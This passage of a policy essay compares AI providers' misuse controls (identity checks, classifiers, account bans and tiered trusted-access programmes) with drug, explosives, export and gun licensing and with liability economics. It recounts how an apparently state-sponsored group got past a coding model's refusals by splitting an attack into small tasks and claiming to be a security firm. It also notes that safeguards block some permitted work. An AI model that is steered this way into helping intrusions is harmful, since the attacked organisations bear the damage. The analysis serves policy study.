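In June 2026, AI companies appealed for tighter US rules on screening DNA orders. They have an obvious interest in such rules, which would place part of the burden of preventing misuse on another industry. But a user who gets instructions from a model still has to obtain the DNA, so a compulsory check by the supplier could catch someone the model's safeguards had missed. When screening is voluntary, careful suppliers pay for the checks and may lose customers to competitors that skip them.

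### The same steps at an API

A provider that runs its model behind an API can take a version of each step. The large providers already do much of this voluntarily.

In 2025, OpenAI introduced organisation verification, which requires developers to present a government-issued identity document before they can use some of its advanced models through the API. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it harder for a banned developer to return under a new company name. Anthropic also asks some Claude users to verify their identity.

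These checks establish less than a DEA registration, which shows that a government agency has approved a pharmacy to handle controlled drugs. A passport identifies the security engineer in the earlier example but doesn't show whether any employer has authorised the test, and an intruder with a clean record can present one too. These checks help mainly by making users easier to trace and bans harder to evade.

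A classifier is a program, often a smaller AI model, that reads requests and answers and flags the forbidden ones. Anthropic has used classifiers to block help with biological and other weapons of mass destruction since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Like the DNA sequence check, a classifier examines the content of the request itself.

AI providers have less time to screen requests than drug distributors have to screen orders. Masters could hold an order while an employee called the pharmacy, and the DEA's 2020 proposal would have allowed a week, but the user of a coding assistant expects an answer in seconds. For most requests, the provider therefore has to act on the classifier's flag without human review, so the classifier's error rate matters more than it would if a person checked the results.

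**Account-level review.** A series of requests can be suspicious even if each one looks harmless, just as an ordinary order can be suspicious if it is the fifth that month. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used the company's coding tool against about 30 organisations. The operators broke the attack into small tasks and told the model they worked for a security company doing defensive tests. This story worked on the model much as the one about the nursing homes had worked on Masters.

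Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days mapping the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. By then the group had succeeded against a small number of its targets. The case supports account-level review, since the provider found an operation that had got past the model's refusals. It also shows that such review is limited when it identifies users only after the model has helped them.

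Banning an account is stricter than refusing one order, because it ends the whole relationship. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its policies. Such figures show that providers act against misuse, but not what share of it they find, because nobody outside the companies knows how many networks went unnoticed.

Providers sometimes share what they learn about misuse. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it. The company banned the accounts, built a new classifier to detect this kind of activity and gave technical details to the authorities. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in March 2025 to share information about threats with one another. These arrangements resemble suspicious-order reports, but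 the companies decide what to share and when.

### Where the drug rules have no counterpart

The table compares the duties of a US drug distributor with the usual position of a provider selling API access in the United States.

| Step | Drug distributor | API provider |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's permission to trade | DEA registration, which the agency can revoke | No equivalent registration to lose |
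| Buyer's eligibility | Government registration | At most an identity document and the provider's own checks |
| Routine sales data | Quarterly reports to the DEA | No equivalent |
| Definition of suspicion | Statute, regulation and published decisions | The provider's own policies and classifiers |
| Suspicious customer | Duty to report | Mostly the provider's choice |
| Suspicious order | Duty to refuse it or resolve the suspicion | Mostly the provider's choice |
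| Customer's purchases elsewhere | Available through a DEA tool | Not visible |

The lack of a duty to report matters most when a provider has found something alarming and must decide what to do. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user whose conversations had raised concerns about violence. Its staff considered alerting the police, but the company concluded that the case did not meet its threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. In February 2026 the user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and OpenAI contacted the Canadian police afterwards.

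A rule modelled on the one in *Masters* would have set a much lower threshold. OpenAI would have had to report the user unless it could dispel the suspicion, whether or not an attack seemed imminent. Nobody can know if a report would have prevented the shooting. The police would also have to sort through reports about novelists, people in distress and people who make tasteless jokes. A mistaken report would be harder for a private person to answer than for a pharmacy, because the person would have to explain a conversation, while a pharmacy is a regulated business with records to show an investigator.

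US law does impose narrower reporting duties. Online services must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse once they know of it. A 2025 California law requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents, a duty aimed at catastrophic harm and serious failures of a model or its security. Neither creates a general duty to report a customer who appears to be preparing a cyberattack.

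Providers also can't see what their customers do elsewhere. Suppose a pharmacy buys 10,000 doses a month from each of five distributors. Each distributor sees a steady, moderate-sized customer, although the pharmacy is buying 50,000 doses a month. Distributors asked the DEA for a way to see such purchases. Since 2019, the agency's ARCOS tool has shown more than 1,500 registered manufacturers and distributors how many others sold a drug to a prospective customer in the latest six months of data, and how much each sold. It conceals the sellers' names, which protects their commercial secrets without hiding the total.

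AI companies exchange threat information that can help them recognise a known group, but they have no shared record of what each customer has done across the industry. An intruder can take advantage of this by dividing work among several providers, each of which may see only a routine programming task.

A central record of AI requests would be harder to build than ARCOS. The drug database can combine sales because every buyer has a registration number and every sale has a quantity. AI users have no common number, and recording their requests would raise much stronger privacy objections than counting pills. The number of requests would also be a weaker guide to potential harm than the number of doses. More doses can supply more people, but an intruder who obtains one working piece of attack code can copy it without making another request.

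## The case for licensing the buyer

A provider that screens requests cannot tell a security engineer from an intruder when both send the same words. But the engineer has an employer, machines to protect and, ideally, enough training to keep attack code from escaping a test. Supporters of buyer-side licensing argue that somebody should check these facts once, before access, and then let the approved buyer work freely.

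Licensing could produce a larger net gain than either policy in the earlier example, where answering all 1,000 requests gained $140,000 and refusing them all gained nothing. Suppose a licensing check approves 900 of the engineers, who each gain $200, and mistakenly approves 5 of the intruders, who each do $1,000 of damage. The net gain is then $180,000 less $5,000, or $175,000, before the cost of the checks. Licensing is better than answering everyone if the 1,000 applications cost less than $35 each, on average, to prepare and review.

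An engineer who sends hundreds of requests a year needs only one approval, so licensing suits professionals who do the same sensitive work every week. It works badly for a student with a single question, because applying may take more time than the answer is worth.

### Explosives ingredients in the European Union

Some chemicals with ordinary household and farm uses can also go into home-made bombs. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) sets different levels of control for them. Anyone may buy acetone, for example, but sellers must report suspicious purchases. Private individuals may not buy, possess or use nine other substances above set concentrations without a licence. Countries may offer licences for four of these, including hydrogen peroxide, but not for the other five. A private buyer needs no licence for hydrogen peroxide solutions of up to 12%, needs one between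 12% and 35%, and cannot legally buy anything stronger.

The authority that issues licences has to consider:

- whether the applicant needs the substance and has a legitimate use for it
- whether a weaker solution or a different substance would do
- the applicant's background, including criminal convictions anywhere in the EU
- how the applicant plans to store it.

The authority must refuse a licence if it has reasonable grounds to doubt the applicant's purpose. A licence lasts three years at most and may cover one purchase or several. The authority can suspend or revoke it, and applicants can appeal.

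At every sale to a private buyer, the shop must still check the buyer's identity and licence and write the amount sold on the licence. The licence therefore keeps a running total of purchases from different shops. AI providers have no such record for customers who divide their work among several companies.

The EU requires licences for amateurs but not for businesses and farmers, whom the seller must screen instead. The seller asks for identification, company details and the intended use, and judges whether that use fits the business. One check is valid for a year unless a later purchase differs significantly from earlier ones. The seller must keep the records for 18 months and report a suspicious transaction within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain the intended use, orders an unusual quantity or insists on paying a large sum in cash.

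It is hard to establish how well this works. The regulation required the European Commission to evaluate it by February 2026, and member states to report each year how many licences they had issued and how many suspicious transactions sellers had reported. In July 2024 the Commission announced plans to revise the rules. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, it aimed to fix shortcomings found in the evaluation and possibly to cover more chemicals.

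Attacks are too rare to be a good measure of how well the controls work. The European Commission names five attacks between 2015 and 2019 in which terrorists used home-made explosives, including those in Paris and Manchester. All five came after the EU adopted an earlier version of the rules in 2013 and before the present version took effect in 2021. The earlier controls therefore did not stop every bomber, but nobody can count the attacks they prevented.

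### Exports and approved end users

US export controls on dual-use goods focus on the end user, the organisation that will finally use the product. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them. Depending on the product and its destination, an exporter may need a licence, and must name the end user when applying for one. For some exports, the foreign buyer must also sign a statement describing the intended use and promising not to divert the goods.

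Even with a signed statement, the exporter has to watch for warning signs. The bureau publishes a list of them, which includes a customer whose business has no use for the product and one who turns down routine installation and training. An exporter who notices such a sign has to resolve the concern before shipping, and can't avoid this duty by telling the sales staff not to ask questions.

US officials also keep lists of buyers they distrust and buyers they have cleared. The Entity List names organisations that they consider a risk to national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send these organisations the goods specified in each entry, which officials often refuse to grant. Under the Validated End User programme, officials vet a company in an eligible country in advance, so exporters can send it approved goods without a licence for each shipment. The company must show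 a record of civilian use and agree to on-site reviews.

A provider's record of banned customers works like the Entity List and has the same weakness, because a banned customer can return under a new name. A new name does little to help a buyer get onto a list of cleared buyers, since a new company has no record to show. Validated End User status is also the closest of these older models to trusted access, because the buyer accepts a demanding check and later inspection in return for faster service.

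### The prescription

Before a patient in the United States can obtain oxycodone, a doctor registered with the DEA must decide that the patient needs it and how much. The patient needs a new prescription each time because federal rules forbid refills of the most tightly controlled medicines. The system therefore checks the doctor's competence and the patient's need, not the patient's character. Oregon legislators once extended the prescription requirement to cold medicines containing an ingredient used to make methamphetamine.

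The pharmacist is also responsible and may not knowingly fill a prescription that a doctor wrote for no legitimate medical purpose. But the system depends on honest doctors, because a doctor who sells prescriptions supplies drug dealers with papers that look genuine to any pharmacist. A corrupt official could sell export approvals in the same way.

The equivalent for AI would be to have a qualified person sign off on each sensitive task. That would tie approval to a specific purpose, but an engineer who had to wait for a signature before every request would lose much of the convenience licensing is supposed to provide.

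### Handgun permits against seller checks

US gun laws offer the most direct comparison between licensing the buyer and making the seller check. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024) explains how the two differ. Under federal law, a licensed dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI, which usually answers within minutes. If the FBI has not finished after three business days, the sale can go ahead. Federal law does not require private sellers to check buyers, though 21 states and the District of Columbia extend the checks to most private handgun sales.

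Under a permit law, the buyer applies to the police before buying from either a dealer or a private seller. The police search local, state and federal records and often take fingerprints.

*Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (Siegel, 2024) compares the two kinds of law across 48 states from 1976 to 2022. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a state's firearm homicide rate after it passes a law with the change over the same years in states that did not pass one. The study controls for poverty, other crime, imprisonment and several other gun laws.

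States that required a permit for every firearm had 18.3% fewer firearm homicides than the model would otherwise predict (95% confidence interval: 1.9% to 32.0% fewer). Universal seller checks without a permit made no clear difference, with an estimated 3.7% increase (interval: 5.3% decrease to 13.6% increase). Permit laws had no clear association with homicides by other means, which makes a general fall in violence in those states a less likely explanation for the lower firearm homicides.

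Siegel does not claim to have shown cause and effect, since states may pass permit laws when gun homicide is already low or falling. Only seven states had such laws, and the two confidence intervals overlap slightly. But the result agrees with two earlier comparisons. In one, which Siegel summarises, Crifasi and colleagues studied urban counties and found 11% fewer firearm homicides where permits were required and 10% more where only seller checks were.

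The other study, *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*, by McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, compares each state after its law changed with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states. According to OrthoAtlanta's *Gun Licensing Laws Help Keep Murders, Suicides Down*, firearm homicide fell by 28% after Connecticut introduced licensing in 1995 and rose by 47% after Missouri repealed it in 2007. Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had introduced seller checks without licences, saw no such benefit. Connecticut also made more use of a law that lets police temporarily remove guns from dangerous people, so licensing may not account for all of the fall there.

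Maryland provided a further test in 2013, when it added a buyer licence to its existing seller checks. Doucette and colleagues estimated that gun-injury hospitalisations were 32.3% lower over the next three years than they would otherwise have been, and 35.7% higher after Missouri's repeal. Their method could not adjust for other gun laws, and Maryland's 2013 act also banned many assault weapons.

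Michigan dropped its licence requirement only for purchases from licensed dealers, who had to run federal checks anyway, and kept it for private sales. Doucette and colleagues found no significant change in hospitalisations, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 10% rise. Licences may therefore matter most where no professional seller checks the buyer. A provider that already screens its customers might gain less from adding a licence than Maryland did.

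Maryland's gun licensing law offers some evidence on how licences work. Webster (2022), a gun policy researcher, reports in slides that the number of guns reaching criminals within a year of sale fell by 76% after the law. In a survey of people on parole or probation in Baltimore, 40% said the law had made guns harder to get. Straw buyers may be more reluctant to give fingerprints to the police than to fill in a form at a shop.

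*Gun Permits May Be More Effective than Background Checks Alone*, from Tufts University School of Medicine, suggests other reasons for the difference. State records include minor offences that federal databases omit, and officials can suspend a permit as soon as its holder commits a disqualifying crime. The permit also saves honest owners effort because it covers several purchases over several years.

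But a permit law both moves the check from the seller to the buyer and makes it more thorough, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. If dealers had to take fingerprints and search state records, their checks might work just as well. The studies support a thorough check before purchase more clearly than they support moving the duty to the buyer.

### How strong the handgun evidence is

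In January, the research organisation RAND (2026) published the last scheduled edition of its decade-long review of gun policy studies. The review drew on 207 studies and reported more confidence than before that permit laws may reduce homicide. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports "limited" evidence that permits reduce firearm homicides and total homicides. There is "moderate" evidence, a higher grade, that dealer background checks reduce firearm homicides and that extending checks to private sales reduces total homicides.

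RAND therefore has more confidence in seller checks, even though the direct comparisons favour permits. Its grades describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, and a large estimated effect can rest on very few cases. *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* notes that all four permit studies it reviewed relied on Connecticut's adoption, Missouri's repeal or both. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* adds that with only 50 states, studies have little statistical power, especially for rare outcomes.

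The evidence on private sales is also mixed. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* concludes that extending background checks to private sales, as states now do it, is not enough to significantly reduce gun homicide.

Gun licensing may also be a poor model for licensing AI users. Police who issue gun permits can search criminal records, which are useful because past violence helps predict future violence. Someone who breaks into computers for a foreign government may have no record. The wait for a permit may also stop someone who wants a gun in a moment of anger, whereas people who plan a computer intrusion can wait for approval. And a wrongly approved AI user can copy working attack code to any number of accomplices, while a wrongly approved gun buyer gets one gun at a time.

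AI should be easier to license than guns in one respect, because a provider can close a user's account, while police who suspend a gun permit still have to find the gun.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Providers now run their own licensing schemes, in which the company, rather than the police or the ministry, decides who qualifies. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program loosens the cybersecurity safeguards on its Claude models for approved users. The program had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three.

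| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, finding and confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing attack tools and exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 |

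A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has agreed to, and a red team is a group that carries out such attacks for a living. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw.

Higher tiers require more evidence. For Defense Access, an individual must show government photo ID and describe the security work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.

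For Red Team Access, a company's own red team must:

- prove that the company has a serious security programme, for instance with a recognised audit certificate or a paid scheme for reporting flaws that has run for at least a year
- name the team and its leader, and say roughly how many people it has
- confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance
- show professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

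Each test needs advance approval, which resembles a prescription, although a colleague of the tester may give it. A specialist testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent sample of work or client reference. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile is usually not enough.

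Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. The applicant has to show that it is allowed to test critical systems and list the tasks it cannot do with Red Team Access. The second requirement resembles the EU rule that an official should ask whether a weaker chemical would be enough.

Approval doesn't remove every limit. Anthropic forbids users in all three tiers from using Claude for mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion or election interference. It also forbids any request with stated malicious intent, but this rule doesn't catch users who hide their intent. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, stay in place.

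Anthropic requires users in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse. Approved buyers therefore give up some privacy in exchange for fewer refusals. However, organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models can do internal work without having their data retained.

Some buyers can benefit from a powerful model without a licence. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product instead runs the model in the background and gives the customer a list of flaws and suggested repairs. Users who cannot prompt the model have much less opportunity to misuse it, so the provider has less need to know who they are.

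### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, divides trusted access into Blue and Red. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking repairs, and is open to applications from individual adults and organisations. Daybreak Red covers advanced security assessments and controlled research into flaws, and individuals can't apply. OpenAI considers the applicant's identity, the intended use and the risks, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

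The level of approval a user needs depends on the model. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and several earlier models. On the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red loosens the safeguards. Red organisations can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised model, but need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The EU similarly sets stricter conditions for stronger solutions of hydrogen peroxide.

Even after a company is approved for looser safeguards, they are off by default, and an administrator decides which staff or projects may turn them on. The company can give its red team more freedom without extending it to the marketing department.

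In the life sciences, OpenAI licenses organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* offers the company's general models to organisations whose biological research fits their institutional mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health and supervised teaching. The more specialised GPT-Rosalind has its own programme, for which *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) set three conditions: research with a clear public benefit, good governance and safety oversight, and secure, controlled access. The programme opened to US business customers in April 2026 and to eligible organisations worldwide in September.

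An amateur biologist without an institution has no obvious route to approval, whereas the EU's licences for explosives ingredients are meant for private individuals. Whether a seller should be free to exclude people without an institution is a separate dispute about fairness.

### The example request at each tier

OpenAI has shown what approval changes, using a request almost identical to the engineer's. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), published in May under the programme's earlier name, reports that the company asked its models for working code to exploit a published flaw in a web programming tool. The stated purpose was to check a repair.

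With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit and offered instead to write a scanner for vulnerable versions or rules for detecting an attack. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. OpenAI then asked for a test against a live internet address. GPT-5.5 refused even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which required stronger verification, built a tool and demonstrated it on a test service.

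From that demonstration and the two companies' current rules, the engineer could expect roughly the following in late 2026:

| Access | Code for use on an isolated test copy | Test against the employer's live systems |
|---|---|---|
| No approval | Probably blocked, with safer help available | Blocked |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Probably allowed as confirmation of a flaw | Probably blocked |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Allowed | Allowed if authorised |
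| Anthropic Specialized Access | Allowed | Allowed if authorised, including on critical systems |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Probably allowed on GPT-6 Sol, blocked on GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably blocked |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Allowed | Allowed if authorised |

The entry for Defense Access is uncertain because Anthropic places confirming flaws in that tier and developing exploits in the next tier up, and the engineer's request involves both. Anthropic also warns that its safeguards block some permitted work in every tier.

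The safer help may be enough for many engineers who lack approval. A scanner can check whether a machine still runs the vulnerable version. But an engineer needs an exploit to confirm that the repair works or that another defence stops the attack.

How easily an intruder could gain access depends on the tier. Someone with a genuine passport and a plausible story might obtain Defense Access, but every request they made would be tied to their verified name. For Red Team Access, the same person would need an established organisation with certified testers. A criminal group could build or buy such a company, but the time and money required would deter many opportunists, though perhaps not a government.

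### Stolen accounts and dishonest insiders

An approved account is worth stealing because it gets fewer refusals and has a good reputation. Nobody can tell from a licence what its holder will do next year, either. Critics can argue that licensing concentrates the danger in a few very permissive accounts.

The programmes impose security conditions in response. Anthropic requires organisations with Defense Access to use a second proof of identity at login and to replace their API keys, the secret codes software uses to log in, at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026, the tier also requires a login method that a fake website cannot capture, such as a physical security key, and no longer accepts long-lived API keys.

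Red Team Access already requires the stronger login. Its users must have company accounts and devices that the organisation controls, and the organisation must restrict outgoing network traffic and run background checks. Specialized Access adds malware protection and a single login system for the whole organisation. In May 2026, OpenAI announced a similar login rule for its most permissive models. It accepts API requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from approved network addresses.

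The caps on the number of users also help. If each user had a 0.1% chance of losing control of an account in a given year, independently of the others, a team of 75 would have about a 7% chance of at least one loss, and a team of 1,000 would have about a 63% chance.

Insiders are harder to stop because they have an approved device, a valid login and a plausible reason for almost any request. Background checks catch only people whose records already show a problem. OpenAI's biology terms require regular reviews of who has access, separation of duties for privileged staff, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The customer must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours, the same deadline the EU sets for reporting stolen explosives ingredients. Retained data can then show who made which requests.

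Much of this relies on customers' own declarations. Anthropic asks organisations to attest that they have the required controls, and OpenAI accepts a similar declaration about logins. By contrast, a Validated End User must accept visits from US officials, and EU countries must have inspectors to check sellers of explosives ingredients. A careless company could sign the declaration and leave its API keys unchanged for months, though Anthropic's systems enforce some of the rules by rejecting keys that last too long.

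The companies have published who qualifies for these programmes and on what terms, but not how often approved users misuse the models. OpenAI's demonstration shows that approval changes what a model will do, but it doesn't show that the right people get approved. To judge the programmes as Siegel judged gun permits, researchers would need to know how many approved accounts were misused, how many honest applicants the companies turned away, and how overall misuse changed after each programme began.

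OpenAI's biology terms also require a customer to cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses the customer's access in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to make such a promise. A university that wants the looser safeguards therefore accepts financial responsibility for its researchers, which gives it a reason to supervise them that an anonymous user with $2,000 does not have.

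## The case for sharing liability between seller and buyer

OpenAI obtained that promise to protect itself. The promise helps a victim only if the victim can first make OpenAI pay, and shared liability would give the victim that right. The case for shared liability starts from the shortfall described earlier, in which an intruder who owns $2,000 does $100,000 of damage and the victim bears the other $98,000.

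In a 1986 article, Steven Shavell showed that people take too little care to prevent harms greater than what they own, because they can't lose more than that. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, which is also the article's title. Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harm Caused by Consumers to Others*, asked who should pay when such people buy a dangerous product and injure someone else with it.

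### The Hay and Spier model

In the model, many sellers compete to supply the same product. A seller can spend an amount x on making each unit safer, and the buyer can spend an amount y on using it carefully. The probability that a unit injures a third party, π(x, y), falls as either of them spends more. An injury costs the victim d, so the full cost of each unit to society is

$$x + y + \pi(x,y)\,d$$

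Ideally, seller and buyer would choose the safety and care that minimize this sum, and people would buy only units worth more to them than the full cost.

The law divides the damages between the buyer and the seller. If the seller's share is δ, competition drives the price down to

$$p = x + \pi(x,y)\,\delta$$

which is the cost of making the product plus the damages the seller expects to pay.

Suppose first that the buyer can afford all of d and the law makes the buyer pay it. The buyer takes the right amount of care, because avoiding an injury saves the buyer its full cost. The buyer will also pay extra for a safety feature that reduces expected damages by more than its price, so sellers compete to offer it. And the buyer purchases only units worth more than their price plus the expected damages. User-only liability therefore produces the ideal outcome. Making the seller pay part of d would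 worsen it by giving the buyer less reason to be careful.

If the buyer's assets, w, are smaller than d, all three results fail. The buyer is careless, won't pay for enough safety, and buys too much because the price leaves out part of the harm. Hay and Spier show that the best rule of strict liability (liability without proof of fault) is then residual liability, under which the buyer pays up to w and the seller pays the rest. The buyer still takes too little care because they can't lose more than w in damages. But the seller now has a reason to make the product safer, and the price rises to cover the harm that the buyer can't pay for.

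The buyer pays first because a rule that made the seller pay for all the harm would remove even the limited incentive that w provides. A tax on sales or compulsory insurance for buyers could also raise the price to the right level. Neither would by itself lead sellers to design safer products, because a seller would owe the same tax on a safe product as on a dangerous one.

### An illustrative provider

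Suppose one account in 100,000 causes $10 million of harm and its user has $50,000. The expected harm is $100 per account. The user's money covers only 50 cents of that, so under residual liability the provider pays the other $99.50. The provider can run a check that costs $20 per account and halves the risk.

| Rule | User's expected bill per account | Provider's expected bill per account | What the check saves the provider in damages |
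|---|---|---|---|
| User alone pays | $0.50 | $0 | $0 |
| Residual liability | $0.50 | $99.50 | $49.75 |
| Provider alone pays | $0 | $100 | $50 |

The check costs $20 and prevents $50 of harm, so society should want it. Under user-only liability, nobody will pay for it, because it saves the user only 25 cents and the provider nothing. Under residual liability, it saves the provider $49.75, so the provider gains $29.75 after paying for the check.

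Making the provider pay everything would have almost the same effect here, because the user is so poor. But if the user were a company with $10 million, its expected bill would fall from $100 to nothing, and it would have much less reason to supervise its staff.

### When harmless customers pay for harmful ones

So far, every buyer in the model has posed the same risk. Suppose instead that 99,000 of the 100,000 accounts are harmless and the other 1,000 each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the $10 million harm. The overall risk is unchanged. A provider that can't tell the groups apart must add $99.50 to everyone's price.

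Harmless customers then pay a total of about $9.85 million towards harm they will never cause. Each risky customer pays $99.50 but adds $9,950 to the provider's expected bill, a subsidy of about $9,850.

If each harmless customer values the service at only $80 more than it costs to run, they will all leave. The provider then has to charge the remaining customers $9,950 each, and intruders who expect to steal more than that will pay it. All the harm still occurs and the harmless customers lose $7.92 million of benefit, so user-only liability would have been better.

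The example meets Hay and Spier's first condition for residual liability to misfire, which is that the most harmful buyers are also the least sensitive to price. The price reflects the average harm across all buyers, but the people who leave when it rises are mostly harmless. This gets worse when a few buyers cause most of the harm, as they do with AI misuse. When harmful buyers are the first to leave, residual liability always does better than user-only liability. If the intruders wouldn't pay $9,950 either, the service would close, and society would avoid $10 million of harm at a cost of $7.92 million.

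Courts could reduce the distortion by making the seller pay less than full damages. But to find the right fraction, they would have to know how each group of customers responds to price, and lower damages would also weaken the seller's incentive to improve the product.

A provider does better if it can recognise some of the risky customers. Suppose its $20 check finds half of them, and it refuses to serve the ones it finds. The checks and the remaining damages then cost about $70 for each customer it still serves. That is less than $80, so the harmless customers stay. Hay and Spier assume that sellers can't tell buyers apart or control the product after the sale. They contrast manufacturers with employers, who can supervise and dismiss their staff. A provider that serves its model through an API is somewhere between the two.

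### When customers differ in wealth

The second condition concerns buyers who differ in how much they can pay in damages. Suppose a provider serves both banks and penniless individuals but can't tell them apart. Under residual liability, it must raise its price to cover harm done by the individuals. A bank would then pay the higher price as well as damages for any harm its own staff caused.

Banks care more about safety because they have more to lose. A competing provider can therefore attract them with a version so restrictive and expensive that the individuals don't want it. The banks avoid subsidizing the individuals, but they end up with more safeguards than are worth having. Hay and Spier find that residual liability is still better than user-only liability if enough buyers are insolvent, and worse if most of them can pay.

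This problem is less serious for AI than it first appears, because it arises only when sellers can't tell which buyers are rich. A bank can show its accounts or buy insurance, and negotiate a contract on that basis. If sellers can observe wealth, every buyer in the economic model gets the right level of safety, and only insolvent buyers pay a premium. Residual liability is therefore easiest to defend for large business customers, whom the provider can identify, and hardest for cheap anonymous access.

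### When the seller shares the guilt

Residual liability requires no wrongdoing by the seller. But a seller can also be liable for participating in the buyer's crime, and two US Supreme Court conspiracy cases show how courts have distinguished participation from merely making a sale.

In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the defendants supplied sugar, yeast and cans that ended up with illegal distillers. Prosecutors argued that the suppliers had joined the distillers' conspiracy by selling goods they knew would be used to make illicit spirits. The Court rejected this argument, holding that supplying an illegal distiller does not by itself make someone part of a conspiracy they know nothing about.

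In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a drug company's conviction for conspiring with a buyer. Direct Sales, a mail-order company in Buffalo, New York, sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a small South Carolina town. Tate came to buy 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. In 1936 federal officials had warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source, and that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was therefore buying at least 300 times as much morphine as an average doctor needed.

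The Court upheld the company's conviction. It relied on:

- **Quantity.** No lawful practice could have explained Tate's orders, which continued for years.
- **Sales methods.** The company advertised by post and offered discounts on bulk purchases, which encouraged doctors to buy more than they needed.
- **Knowledge.** The officials' warning and the size of the orders made it hard for the company to claim that it didn't know what Tate was doing.

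The product also mattered. Anyone may buy sugar, and a large order has many innocent explanations. Morphine was a restricted drug, so a supplier who saw large orders for it had much stronger grounds to conclude that the buyer was breaking the law.

A general chatbot subscription is closer to sugar. A provider would be closer to Direct Sales if it sold a permissive hacking model, offered volume discounts to a customer whose requests made no sense for a security firm, and continued after a police warning. Few misuse cases will be like this, and *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* have since confirmed that ordinary sales to a mix of customers are not enough to make a seller complicit. Victims who want a provider to share liability will usually need to show carelessness or a defective product instead.

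### The opioid settlements

The largest recent example of sellers paying for harm that involved other people's misuse is the US opioid litigation, which involved the same trade as *Direct Sales*. States and thousands of cities and counties sued the companies that made, distributed and dispensed opioid painkillers. They argued that the companies had helped create a public nuisance by promoting the drugs misleadingly or failing to stop suspicious sales. Most of the large companies settled.

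| Company | Role | Agreed payment |
|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen | Distributors | Up to $21 billion over 18 years |
| Johnson & Johnson | Manufacturer | Up to $5 billion over nine years |
| Teva and Allergan | Manufacturers | Up to about $6.6 billion together |
| CVS and Walgreens | Pharmacies | More than $10 billion together |
| Walmart | Pharmacy | About $3.1 billion |
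| Purdue Pharma and its owners, the Sackler family | Manufacturer | Up to about $7.4 billion |

Companies at every level of the supply chain paid. Most of the money goes to state and local governments for treatment and prevention, so it compensates individual victims only indirectly.

The three distributors also had to change how they monitor customers. They agreed to set up an independent clearinghouse that combines their shipping data, to help detect pharmacies that divide their orders among several suppliers. They must stop and report suspicious orders, as the law already required, and cut off pharmacies that show specified signs of diversion. They must also keep sales staff from influencing decisions about suspicious orders, to address a conflict of interest that had undermined their earlier screening.

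The settlements show that litigation can get money and better monitoring from sellers. They are weaker evidence that liability deters misuse, because the main agreements came roughly a decade after opioid prescribing peaked. They also leave the legal theory unsettled. A federal judge in West Virginia ruled for the three distributors in 2022, and an appeals court revived that case in 2025.

The new monitoring also hurt honest buyers. In 2023 pharmacists complained that distributors were blocking orders for controlled medicines that patients needed, and wouldn't tell pharmacies the limits on their orders. A distributor that is liable for diverted pills but bears little of the harm from a missed prescription has reason to be too strict.

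### Product liability in the European Union

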